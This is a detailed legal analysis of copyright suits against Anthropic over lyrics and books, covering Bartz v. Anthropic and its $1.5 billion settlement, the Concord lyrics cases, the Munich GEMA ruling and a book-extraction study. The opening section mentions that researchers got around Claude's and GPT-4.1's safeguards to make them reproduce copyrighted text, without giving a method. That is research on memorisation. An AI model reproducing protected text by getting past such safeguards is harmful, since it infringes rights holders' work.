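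In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it. When a model complied, the researchers kept asking for more, then measured how much of the book it had reproduced in long, nearly exact passages.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the scores were 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Claude's score shows that an Anthropic model had memorised almost an entire novel. The scores are not a fair ranking, because the researchers used different settings for each model and had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 before either would continue the text.

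A lyric is far shorter than a novel, so a model that can store a novel can presumably store a lyric. But the experiment did not test lyrics, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025. The experiment makes Reservoir's allegation more believable but does not confirm it for any of the 853 songs.

Anthropic could argue that the user pasted in some of the matching words, or that Claude found them through a web search while answering. A short match may also be coincidence, since many choruses consist of common phrases. To rule these explanations out, Reservoir would need the full conversation, the model's settings and an overlap too long to be coincidence. Remakes are harder to judge than recitations, because a model can borrow a song's theme and structure, which copyright protects less, without copying many of its words.

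Even a perfect recitation would not show which collection the lyric came from, because Claude could have learned the same verse from a lyrics site, a book or a fan's post. If Claude repeated an unusual error from a lyrics site, such as a misheard line, that site would become a likely source. The lyrics site Genius once planted a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its lyrics to support its claim that Google was copying them.

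Claude's refusal to reproduce a lyric doesn't prove that Anthropic didn't train it on the song. Safeguards can stop a model from repeating a lyric it has memorised, and a model can be trained on a song without memorising it.

Some older examples come from a set of conversations that Anthropic published in 2022 and that was used to train its models on human preferences. According to Music Business Worldwide, Round Hill says that one response quotes "Let It Go" and another turns the words of "Eleanor Rigby" into a short story. Round Hill owns neither song, but cites them to show that Claude reproduces lyrics in general. The examples suggest that early Anthropic models had learned song lyrics, but they aren't direct evidence about Reservoir's songs or recent models.

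### The Munich ruling on memorised lyrics

The collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich found that memorising the lyrics inside a model was itself a reproduction of them, according to The Next Web's *Sony Music and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over song lyrics*. The court also found that showing the lyrics to users was communication to the public, which is a separate right under German law.

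OpenAI had argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they learn from the training data as a whole. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics and inferred that the models had stored the lyrics, because it found the songs too long and complex for the matches to be coincidence.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in European law that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The court rejected this argument because permanent memorisation went beyond temporary copying for analysis. The Next Web adds that the rights holder had opted out, which the law allows.

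The judgment was not yet final when Sony and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic in late summer 2026. German litigants normally have one month to appeal after receiving the full written judgment, so an appeal was almost certainly under way by then. A higher court could still reject the finding on memorisation.

Neither this ruling nor the one against Suno binds an American judge. The finding on storage would matter most to Reservoir if it asked for an order against Claude's weights, because a judge would first have to decide whether the weights are a copy. The Munich court's reasoning offers one way to conclude that they are, at least for songs that the model can be shown to reproduce.

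## Bartz v. Anthropic, the authors' case over pirated books

The judge in *Bartz* had internal Anthropic documents and employee testimony showing how the company had acquired pirated books. Anthropic got many of them by torrenting, which means downloading a file in pieces from other people who already have it. Reservoir does not yet have comparable evidence about lyrics.

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024 on behalf of themselves and other authors. They accused the company of infringing their copyrights by pirating their books to build a library and then copying the books again to train Claude.

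### How Anthropic collected its books

Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) traces the collection to the company's first weeks. Co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 in early 2021, knowing that it consisted of unauthorised copies. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen). In July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). These figures include duplicates of the same title. Bartz's novel *The Herd*, for example, turned up five times.

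Anthropic could have bought many of these books, but Alsup found that it preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". For legal reasons, the company later became less keen on training with pirated books, but it kept the files.

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of print books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

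According to Alsup, Anthropic used parts of all three pirate collections to train various models. That is compatible with Anthropic's later certification about LibGen and PiLiMi if the models trained on those files never went on sale. The certification does not cover Books3, so that collection is the most likely of the three to have supplied lyrics to a publicly available Claude model.

### What Alsup decided

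Anthropic asked for summary judgment on fair use, arguing that all its copying served one purpose, training. The authors said that building a library was a separate use. Alsup agreed with them, and he also separated the books Anthropic had bought from those it had pirated. On 23 June 2025 he ruled on each use:

| Factor | Training models | Scanning bought books | Keeping pirated books |
|---|---|---|---|
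| Purpose and character | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against Anthropic |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount used | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup compared training Claude on books to a person reading them to learn to write. He reasoned that people may have to pay for a book, but they don't pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He considered training highly transformative because its purpose was to generate new text, not to replace the books.

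The authors argued that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. Alsup assumed this was true and still ruled for Anthropic, because copies inside a model served the same transformative purpose. A finding like the Munich court's, that a model's weights contain the lyrics, would therefore not have been enough to change his ruling.

Alsup put a lot of weight on what Claude showed its users. The authors did not allege that it had ever given anyone an infringing copy of their work, and Anthropic had software to filter its answers. This helped Anthropic on the third fair use factor. It had copied whole books, but Alsup cared more about how much of them reached the public, and there was no evidence that any of the text had. He wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case, which the authors could bring if such outputs appeared.

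The authors also made two arguments about the market. One was that Claude would produce a flood of competing books, which Loeb & Loeb call "market dilution". Alsup assumed this would happen, but said the complaint was like objecting to schools that teach children to write well, and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

The authors also argued that Anthropic had deprived them of fees for licensing books as training data. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it. The issue is somewhat circular, because whether an author is entitled to be paid for training depends on whether training is fair use, and the lost fees are supposed to help decide that. A judge who followed Alsup would disregard Reservoir's lost training fees too, though not necessarily any fees it lost because people read lyrics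 in Claude instead of on a licensed site.

Alsup approved the scanning on narrower grounds than Anthropic had offered. Anthropic had bought each print copy, destroyed it, and kept one digital copy in its place without sharing it outside the company. Alsup treated this as a change of format that saved space and made the text searchable, which would have been fair use even if Anthropic had never trained a model on the scans. This reasoning could help Anthropic with lyrics in songbooks or memoirs it bought, but not with lyrics it copied from websites.

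The pirated library was different because Anthropic had not paid for any of it. Each download replaced a copy it could have bought. Anthropic argued that the downloads were a step towards training, so they were fair use if training was. Alsup rejected this because the company had kept the books indefinitely, including ones it had decided never to train on, and because hundreds of engineers could copy them for other purposes.

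He also doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was for sale, even someone who immediately put it to a fair use and then deleted it. But he said he did not need to decide that, so his order still allows Anthropic to argue fair use if it took some lyrics from a pirate source, used them only for training and kept nothing else.

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the resulting damages. His ruling did not find Anthropic liable for those copies because the authors had not asked for summary judgment. He added that Anthropic's later purchase of some of the same books would not excuse the piracy but might reduce the damages it owed.

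### The $1.5 billion settlement

The trial never took place. Alsup allowed the case to continue as a class action for copyright owners of books in the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads, which left out books that appeared only in Books3. Each book also needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a copyright registration made early enough. The final list had 482,460 works. Anthropic would have owed about $362 million at the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per work, or about $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement.

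Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the decision to let the case proceed as a class action, but reached a preliminary settlement on 26 August 2025, according to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, called the ruling on training a landmark and said the settlement would resolve the authors' remaining "legacy claims", as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025).

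Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) puts the fund at $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before costs. By mid-April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. The authors' lawyers requested $187.5 million in fees, and Martínez-Olguín awarded them about $101.6 million.

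Unclaimed shares go to the other claimants, so the payment for each claimed work should still be slightly above $3,000 after fees and expenses. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that the novelist Courtney Milan calculated $3,127. Authors and publishers commonly split the money equally if their contract is still in force. If the rights have gone back to the author, the author gets all of it.

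The administrator is paying in instalments because Anthropic is too. *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, gives the first payment as about $2,203.56 a work and reports that Anthropic still owes another $450 million plus interest. The administrator later moved the expected payment date to the week of 23 November, according to its website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

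Two law firms that got no share of the fees have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Writer Beware reports that a class member filed a notice of appeal against the settlement itself on 31 August. The member's objections include the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books.

In return for payment, class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed works, up to 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over Claude's outputs or later conduct. Owners of unlisted works gave up no claims, as the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) stresses. The settlement is therefore unlikely to bar Reservoir's claims, unless Reservoir owned rights in a listed book, such as a songbook. Even then, the parties might dispute whether the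 release covered each song as well as the book.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Reservoir's suit probably creates such a duty for files that could contain its lyrics.

### What Reservoir can use

The most useful finding for Reservoir may be that Mann knew Books3 was pirated when he downloaded it. Alsup noted that bad faith would matter in deciding whether infringement was wilful, and about $102 million of Reservoir's potential award depends on wilfulness. But someone who knows that a collection of books is pirated does not necessarily believe that crawling a public lyrics page is unlawful.

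The ruling on the library also gives Reservoir a claim that doesn't depend on training. If a pirated songbook in Anthropic's library contained one of the 853 lyrics, Reservoir could argue that keeping the copy was infringement even if no model was trained on it. Reservoir would still have to find its own songs in the files. Other music publishers sued over torrented lyrics in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026).

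The downloads took place more than four years before Reservoir sued, so Anthropic may argue that the claim is too late. Reservoir could answer that it could not have known about the downloads until the details emerged in *Bartz*.

Reservoir's lawyers also know of at least one document to ask for. During *Bartz*, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the mix of data used for various models, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled. Such a spreadsheet could show which collections went into which model, but it might not list individual songs.

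At the Bartz rate of $3,000 per work, Reservoir's 853 songs would come to about $2.6 million. That is a reasonable starting point for negotiations but a poor prediction of the final settlement. Anthropic settled Bartz to avoid a trial over pirated copies, after a judge had rejected its fair use defence for them. Reservoir has no such ruling, and much of its case concerns lyrics from ordinary web pages. The damages it could seek are also far below the $72 billion Anthropic risked in Bartz.

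On the other hand, the authors gave up only their claims over past copying. Reservoir would presumably want more, because it would also be giving up its claims over outputs and its two DMCA counts. Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own lawsuits, so some book owners evidently thought $3,000 was too little even for the narrower release.

### Why another judge could decide differently

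One district judge's ruling does not bind another, even in the same court. A Ninth Circuit decision on fair use would have bound every district judge in the circuit, but the parties settled before the court issued one. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal closed the case without setting a precedent.

Two days after Alsup's order, in another case brought by authors, *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court criticised Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren. Chhabria thought large numbers of competing machine-written works could count as market harm, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of it.

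Alsup also left open how to treat text from the web, where Reservoir says most of the lyrics came from. He noted that Anthropic might have copied parts of the authors' books from reviews or blog posts, but he did not rule on this because neither side had raised it. He objected to the pirated library largely because Anthropic had avoided paying for books that were on sale. That objection is harder to apply to a lyrics page, which is usually free to read. Reservoir could reply that the site pays for the right to show the words, and that Anthropic could have sought a licence too.

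A chatbot can also replace lyrics more easily than books. Few people would read a novel by prompting Claude for one page at a time, but a single answer can contain all the words of a song. Reservoir alleges that Claude still gives such answers. If it can prove that for its own songs, Anthropic can no longer rely on the fact that mattered most to Alsup when he approved training.

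## The first publishers' suit and the fight over fair use

In their 2023 suit against Anthropic, known as *Concord I*, Universal, Concord and ABKCO claim that Claude reproduced the lyrics of all 499 songs at issue, word for word or nearly so. They say the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had no such evidence. Judge Eumi Lee must decide whether Anthropic's use of the lyrics was fair, and she heard the main arguments on 21 October 2026, the day Reservoir sued.

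### From Nashville to San Jose

Eight companies from the three publishing groups filed the suit on 18 October 2023. It covered roughly 500 songs, according to Fortune, and the count was 499 by the time the publishers asked for summary judgment. The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026) mentions songs by Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys.

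The publishers sued in the Middle District of Tennessee, which includes Nashville. In June 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw sent the case to Northern California, where Anthropic is based (Justia docket, *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*). Ninth Circuit precedents therefore govern the case, as they will Reservoir's.

Lee also inherited an undecided request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case is pending. The publishers wanted her to require Anthropic to keep the guardrails that stop Claude from reciting protected lyrics, and to bar it from training future models on their songs. Lee questioned both sides about the request for four hours in November 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Spar Over AI's Lyrical Intentions* (2024).

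The two sides resolved the guardrails question by agreement early in 2025. Anthropic agreed to guardrails against reproducing lyrics, but the deal put no limits on lyrics in its training data (TBPN Digest, 2025). The publishers kept their infringement claims and were still pursuing them in court in October 2026, although some press reports have wrongly treated the agreement as a settlement of the whole lawsuit.

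On 25 March 2025 Lee refused the other half of the request, a ban on training. She found it too broad and said the publishers had not shown "irreparable harm", according to Claims Journal (2025). She did not decide whether training was fair use. The publishers said they remained confident in their wider case, and Anthropic called the request "disruptive and amorphous". Lee's refusal is a bad sign for the permanent injunction Reservoir wants, because Reservoir would also have to show harm that money cannot repair. However, Reservoir would be asking after a finding of infringement, whereas the publishers asked before one.

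### Who copies a lyric when a user asks for it?

The publishers originally sued Anthropic over its users' infringement as well as its own. The claims about users were for contributory and vicarious infringement. Under the tests Lee applied, contributory infringement required Anthropic to know about the users' infringement and contribute to it. Vicarious infringement required that Anthropic could have stopped the users and that it profited from their infringement. Both claims required that a user had infringed.

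Lee dismissed both in March 2025 but let the publishers try again. They had alleged only that unidentified users might prompt Claude for lyrics, which was not enough, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

The publishers returned with a better argument, based on the guardrails. They alleged that the guardrails detected users asking for lyrics and notified Anthropic each time, and that Anthropic had collected prompts and infringing answers while improving the guardrails. On 6 October 2025 Lee ruled that these allegations, if true, meant Anthropic had "actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. She also found it plausible that Anthropic profited from the outputs, according to Loeb & Loeb's account.

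Anthropic says the publishers dropped both claims the night before it filed its main brief in April 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). If so, to win their claim over Claude's outputs, the publishers must show that Anthropic itself did the copying.

Anthropic argues that the direct infringer is the person who types the prompt, not the company, much as the customer who uses a photocopier makes the copy, not the machine's owner. Lawyers call this a question of volition, meaning whose conduct caused the copying.

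The photocopier comparison is weak because a photocopier has nothing to copy until the customer brings a page, whereas Anthropic had trained Claude on the lyrics before any user arrived. In their March 2026 motion, Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that Anthropic chose the training data and built the system that delivers the words. They add that Claude sometimes produced their lyrics for users who had not asked for them. Under Anthropic's theory, those users would have infringed without knowing it.

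Anthropic's position is more persuasive when a user asks for the full lyrics of a named song, because the user has chosen what to copy. But even then, the guardrails count against Anthropic, because they suggest it can decide whether the user gets the lyrics. The publishers make this argument in their August reply, which PayAuthors summarises in *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

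Anthropic also objects that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs at issue. The publishers cite rulings that a defendant can infringe by supplying a copy to the copyright owner's investigator. Those rulings help them prove infringement, and an investigator's prompt shows as well as any other user's that Claude could reproduce a song. But it is much weaker evidence of lost business, because the investigator would not have visited a lyrics site instead.

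This dispute matters a lot to Reservoir because its three counts don't include a separate claim over infringement by users. If Lee decided that users cause Claude's outputs, Reservoir might need to add one. The outputs could still help it prove what Anthropic copied for training.

### The motions for summary judgment

Both sides want Lee to decide fair use without a trial. On 23 March 2026, the publishers asked for a ruling that Anthropic had infringed all 499 songs and that neither the training nor the outputs were fair use. Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April. The publishers replied on 17 August and Anthropic on 8 September.

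Outside groups also filed briefs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists two supporting the publishers and four supporting Anthropic, and its author discloses taking part in one of the four.

The most relevant brief on the publishers' side comes from eight music trade groups led by the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels. In RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the groups disclose that two of them have members that are plaintiffs or affiliates of plaintiffs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, backs Anthropic in the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

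### Why Anthropic copied the lyrics

The first fair use factor is the purpose of the copying, and both sides rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). That case concerned a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine, and Goldsmith also made money by licensing her photographs to magazines. The Supreme Court held that the two uses had much the same purpose, despite Warhol's new style.

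The publishers say Anthropic's purpose also matched theirs. They say Anthropic's internal records show that it trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for lyrics. The publishers have licensed other companies to meet the same demand.

Anthropic describes a much broader purpose. According to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026), the company compares training to human reading and argues that the process gives Claude abilities far beyond the text it learned from, such as reasoning and writing code.

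The publishers reply that nobody has shown that their songs taught Claude to write code or interpret an X-ray. In their view, Lee should ask what Anthropic did with these lyrics, not what it did with the internet as a whole. They complain that the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* looked at training in general and gave too little weight to the money the defendants were making from it.

Anthropic says it never went looking for lyrics. It says it needed essentially all the public text on the internet to build a general-purpose model, and that lyrics were a tiny part of the hundreds of billions of words it collected, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). This makes it harder to believe that Anthropic was trying to build a lyrics service, but it also lets the publishers ask why Anthropic copied their songs at all. In *Warhol*, the Supreme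 Court left room for a copier with a similar commercial purpose to offer some other justification. The publishers argue that Anthropic cannot have such a justification because it had no particular need for their lyrics.

That argument would require copiers to show a need for each work, which may rule out copying that courts have allowed. Google did not need any particular novel to build its book search engine, yet in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) a federal appeals court held that scanning millions of books for it was fair use. No single work matters much to a tool that depends on a huge collection, so hardly anyone copying on that scale could meet the requirement.

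The publishers do have an argument that was unavailable against Google, which showed its users only short extracts. Claude allegedly gave users the whole song. It therefore matters whether training and output count as one use or two. The publishers treat them as parts of a single plan, in which Anthropic trained Claude on the lyrics so that it could repeat them. Anthropic says they are two uses, and that *Warhol* requires Lee to assess each separately.

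Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Bartz*, where it argued that all its copying served one purpose. The two positions can be reconciled because the acts are different, but in each case Anthropic has chosen the division that helps its argument.

If Lee separates them, word-for-word outputs will be hard to defend as fair use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified that models should not output copyrighted content because doing so is against the law. His view of the law doesn't bind Lee, and he was not talking about training. But his testimony helps explain why Anthropic puts so much effort into arguing that such outputs are rare and that users cause them.

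Anthropic cites its guardrails as evidence that it never meant Claude to recite songs. It says it has long used guardrails and later strengthened them. The publishers say Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). The timing matters because a guardrail added in late 2023 is weak evidence of why Anthropic copied a lyric in 2021.

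The publishers' best precedent on AI training is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), from a federal court in Delaware. Ross had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal points to train a legal search tool that competed directly with Thomson Reuters's own, and the judge held that this use was not transformative. But Ross's tool did not generate text, and Claude competes with lyrics sites in only a small share of what it does. The judge also allowed an immediate appeal, so the ruling may be overturned.

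### Creative works, copied whole

The second factor, the nature of the work, favours the publishers. The Ninth Circuit has held that song lyrics are at the core of what copyright protects. But the advantage may be small, because Alsup also counted this factor against Anthropic in *Bartz* and still found the training to be fair use.

The third factor, the amount copied, could matter more than it did in *Bartz*, where there was no evidence that any of the text had reached the public. Here the publishers say that Claude gave verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics for every song on their list when asked directly, and that it also produced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct prompts. Robert Leonard, a linguistics expert they hired to compare the outputs with the songs, found substantial word-for-word overlap.

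Anthropic's own expert calls the current guardrails "extremely effective". Both experts could be right, since the publishers' tests may have found problems in older versions of Claude that newer versions don't have. An effective filter would reduce future harm but would not undo copies that Claude had already given out.

Reservoir's allegation about remakes could matter here because it would suggest a gap in the guardrails that Anthropic's expert praises. Reservoir's position would be stronger if it had an output for every song on the list, as the earlier publishers claim to have.

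### Lost visits to lyrics sites

The publishers allege three kinds of market harm under the fourth fair use factor. One is that Claude gives away lyrics that LyricFind, Musixmatch, Genius, Spotify and others pay to license. People use those services to look up a song, identify one from a half-remembered line or find a translation, and the publishers say Claude has answered all three kinds of request with their lyrics.

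Anthropic relies on an expert analysis finding that Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics. The publishers answer that they don't have to prove a past loss. Courts also consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, and lyrics licences would be hard to sell if every chatbot recited songs on request.

It is hard to decide which conduct to imagine becoming widespread. If it is chatbots freely reciting lyrics, the publishers should win this point, but if it is training with working guardrails, the harm to lyrics sites would be small. So this argument, too, partly depends on whether Lee treats training and output as one use.

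The publishers also license lyrics for samples, sheet music, karaoke and greeting cards. They say Claude's altered versions of their songs compete with these licensed adaptations. Reservoir's allegation about remakes is closer to this claim than to one about plain recitation.

### Competing songs and *Kadrey v. Meta*

The publishers' more ambitious theory is that Claude harms songwriters even when it copies none of their words, because it helps people produce large numbers of new lyrics. They take this theory from *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which a group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books.

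Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025 for lack of evidence, but most of his reasoning favored copyright owners. He wrote that an AI model can produce competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity a person needs. Those works could flood the market and weaken the incentive to write, even if none of them infringed. He expected copyright owners to win many cases with this "market dilution" argument.

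Streaming shows how dilution might work in music. A service such as Spotify pays rights holders from a shared pool, according to their share of total plays. Suppose the pool is $1 million and one publisher's songs get 100 of every 1,000 plays, which earns it $100,000. If listeners then add 50 plays of AI-generated songs to every 1,000, the publisher's songs still get 100 plays, but its share falls to 100 in 1,050 and its income drops by almost 5%, to about $95,200.

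The RIAA and the other trade groups cite figures from the streaming service Deezer to argue that this is already happening. By November 2025, Deezer was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, over a third of all deliveries. But these figures count uploads, and a track takes money from the pool only if someone plays it.

Anthropic cited a statement by Universal, the parent of several of the publishers. In March 2026 Universal told investors it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. The statement can't help the publishers, since the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost for lack of evidence, but it concerned only current revenue, and the fourth fair use factor also covers potential markets.

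The evidence about Claude itself also looks thin. At the October hearing, the publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). That is about 650 a day, or a little over 1% of the number of AI-generated tracks reaching Deezer each day. Many of those requests were presumably for things like birthday songs that would never reach a streaming service. The AI-generated tracks on Deezer come largely from music generators such as Suno, so the publishers would have to explain why harm from those tracks counts against Anthropic.

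Causation is also a problem. Claude could probably still write a passable chorus if Anthropic had left these 499 songs out of its training data. The publishers can answer that Lee must consider the effect of everyone training on lyrics without permission, and a model trained without any modern songs might write much worse ones.

Even with better evidence, the publishers would need Lee to accept that this kind of competition counts against fair use. Anthropic says fair use is about substitution, not competition. EFF argues that copyright protects an author's particular expression, so a new song that borrows only a style or theme takes nothing the author owns. It compares the fear of AI songs to portrait painters' fear of the camera, and says Congress should decide whether songwriters need new protection.

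The trade groups reply that Anthropic did copy protected expression during training, and that the Copyright Act requires judges to consider "the effect of the use" without excluding effects of this sort. The statute's wording supports them but does not settle the argument, because the Supreme Court has held that some real effects don't count. If a parody makes people stop buying the original song, for example, the song's owner cannot count those lost sales as harm under the fourth factor. The trade groups accept this but argue that Claude's lyrics are different because they do not comment on anyone's song. Lee may have to choose between Chhabria's view and Alsup's.

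### Lost fees for training

The publishers' remaining theory is that Anthropic deprived them of licence fees for the training itself. They say copyright owners have signed hundreds of licensing agreements with AI developers, and that the publishers themselves have licensed songs to the music companies Udio and Klay Vision for training.

Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this theory in the book cases. It is circular here, as it was in *Bartz*, because Anthropic owes the fees only if training is not fair use.

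RIAA tries to answer the charge of circularity by pointing to real licensing deals. It relies on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which a federal appeals court in New York held that Texaco's photocopying of journal articles harmed publishers, partly because companies could already buy licences for it. On this view, a lost licence fee counts as harm if the market is "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", even if that market is new.

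Texaco's scientists, though, were copying articles to read them, which is what the publishers sold them for. That case is less helpful if Lee decides that training has a different purpose. Most of the deals in the brief also involve music generators. The closest to *Concord I* are the AI licences that the publishing arms of Sony, Universal and Warner signed with Musixmatch in October 2025, because they concern lyrics. The trade groups do not say whether those licences would let anyone train a general-purpose language model.

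Supporters of the two sides also disagree about what a licensing requirement would do to AI. EFF says that Common Crawl holds more than 9.5 petabytes of web data, and that finding and paying everyone with rights in it would be virtually impossible. It warns that only the richest companies could try. The trade groups reply that Anthropic, valued at $380 billion in February 2026, can afford to pay, and that music companies already license millions of songs at a time.

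Anthropic describes lyrics as a tiny by-product, which weakens EFF's warning in this case because leaving them out should do the company little harm. The warning is stronger if every other group of copyright owners wins the same right. News articles, forum posts and recipes may each be a small part of the web, but a developer that had to remove or license all of them would have little free material left to train on.

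### The October hearings

Lee heard the motions at an all-day hearing in San Jose on 21 October 2026. She appeared open to Anthropic's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also wondered aloud how to "slice and dice" the case.

She pressed the publishers to explain how Claude's ability to write lyrics showed that demand for their songs was under threat. Sonal Mehta, representing Anthropic, argued that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other language model, EconoTimes reported.

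Lee's remark about mash-ups is relevant to Reservoir's suit, which alleges that users asked for remakes of songs, but it doesn't mean that every remake would be fair use. The publishers can cite *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a book combining Dr. Seuss's work with *Star Trek* was not fair use. That book closely copied Seuss's illustrations, however. An AI remake that kept a song's subject and a few of its phrases would be much easier to defend than one that kept whole verses.

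A hearing on 30 October was scheduled for the remaining disputes over expert witnesses. Lee used it to criticize Anthropic's fair use arguments, which she called "slippery", and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

Lee's frustration is understandable because a full recitation, an altered version of a song and a new lyric raise different questions about copying and market harm. If Anthropic defends training by pointing to new lyrics, and answers complaints about recitation by pointing to its users, she needs to know which outputs belong in which group. Her comments at the two hearings do not necessarily conflict, since she can think that some outputs are fair use and still be annoyed with Anthropic for blurring the differences between kinds of output.

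Lee had not ruled on the motions by 5 December 2026. On 4 November, a judge reportedly dismissed lyrics claims against Anthropic and Amodei in the publishers' second suit, which covers more than 20,000 songs. The publishers may amend that complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### What a ruling would mean for Reservoir

Lee could decide the whole fair use question, decide it for some kinds of copying, or leave disputed facts for a jury. These are the main possibilities:

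| Ruling in *Concord I* | Likely effect on Reservoir's case |
|---|---|
| Training is fair use and users cause the outputs | Reservoir's infringement count is in serious trouble, apart from any claim over pirated copies |
| Training is fair use but Anthropic is responsible for infringing outputs | Reservoir needs an infringing output for each song |
| Training on lyrics is not fair use | Reservoir has a strong argument on its main claim, but must still prove that its songs were in the data |
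| A jury must resolve disputed facts | Reservoir gets limited guidance until after a trial |

None of these rulings would bind Reservoir. It is not a party to *Concord I* and has had no chance to present evidence there, so it could still argue the same questions if Anthropic won that case. It could also offer better evidence of market harm, or show that newer versions of Claude behave differently from the ones the earlier publishers tested.

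Anthropic would have somewhat less freedom if it lost the first case. Since *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), federal courts have sometimes prevented a defendant from reopening an issue it fully argued and lost against someone else. Reservoir could try to use that rule after a final judgment in the first case. Anthropic would reply that the issue is different because fair use depends on the particular songs, models and outputs. It could also object that Reservoir waited to see how the first case went before suing, although Reservoir filed before any ruling.

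Lee's reasoning may matter more in practice than these formal rules, especially if she takes over Reservoir's case as a related one. An appeal could change that, because a Ninth Circuit decision on fair use in *Concord I* would bind whichever judge hears Reservoir's case.

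## The second Concord suit, over songbooks taken from pirate libraries

Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic again on 28 January 2026, in a case known as *Concord II*. This time they also accuse the company of torrenting pirated songbooks, which they say was infringement whether or not Anthropic trained a model on the books.

### Why there are two suits

The publishers first tried to bring the piracy claims into *Concord I*. They say they learned of the torrenting in July 2025, from Judge Alsup's rulings in *Bartz*. On 11 August they asked Judge Lee for permission to amend their complaint, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). They wanted to add the downloads to their existing claims and bring new claims that Anthropic had distributed their songs by uploading them.

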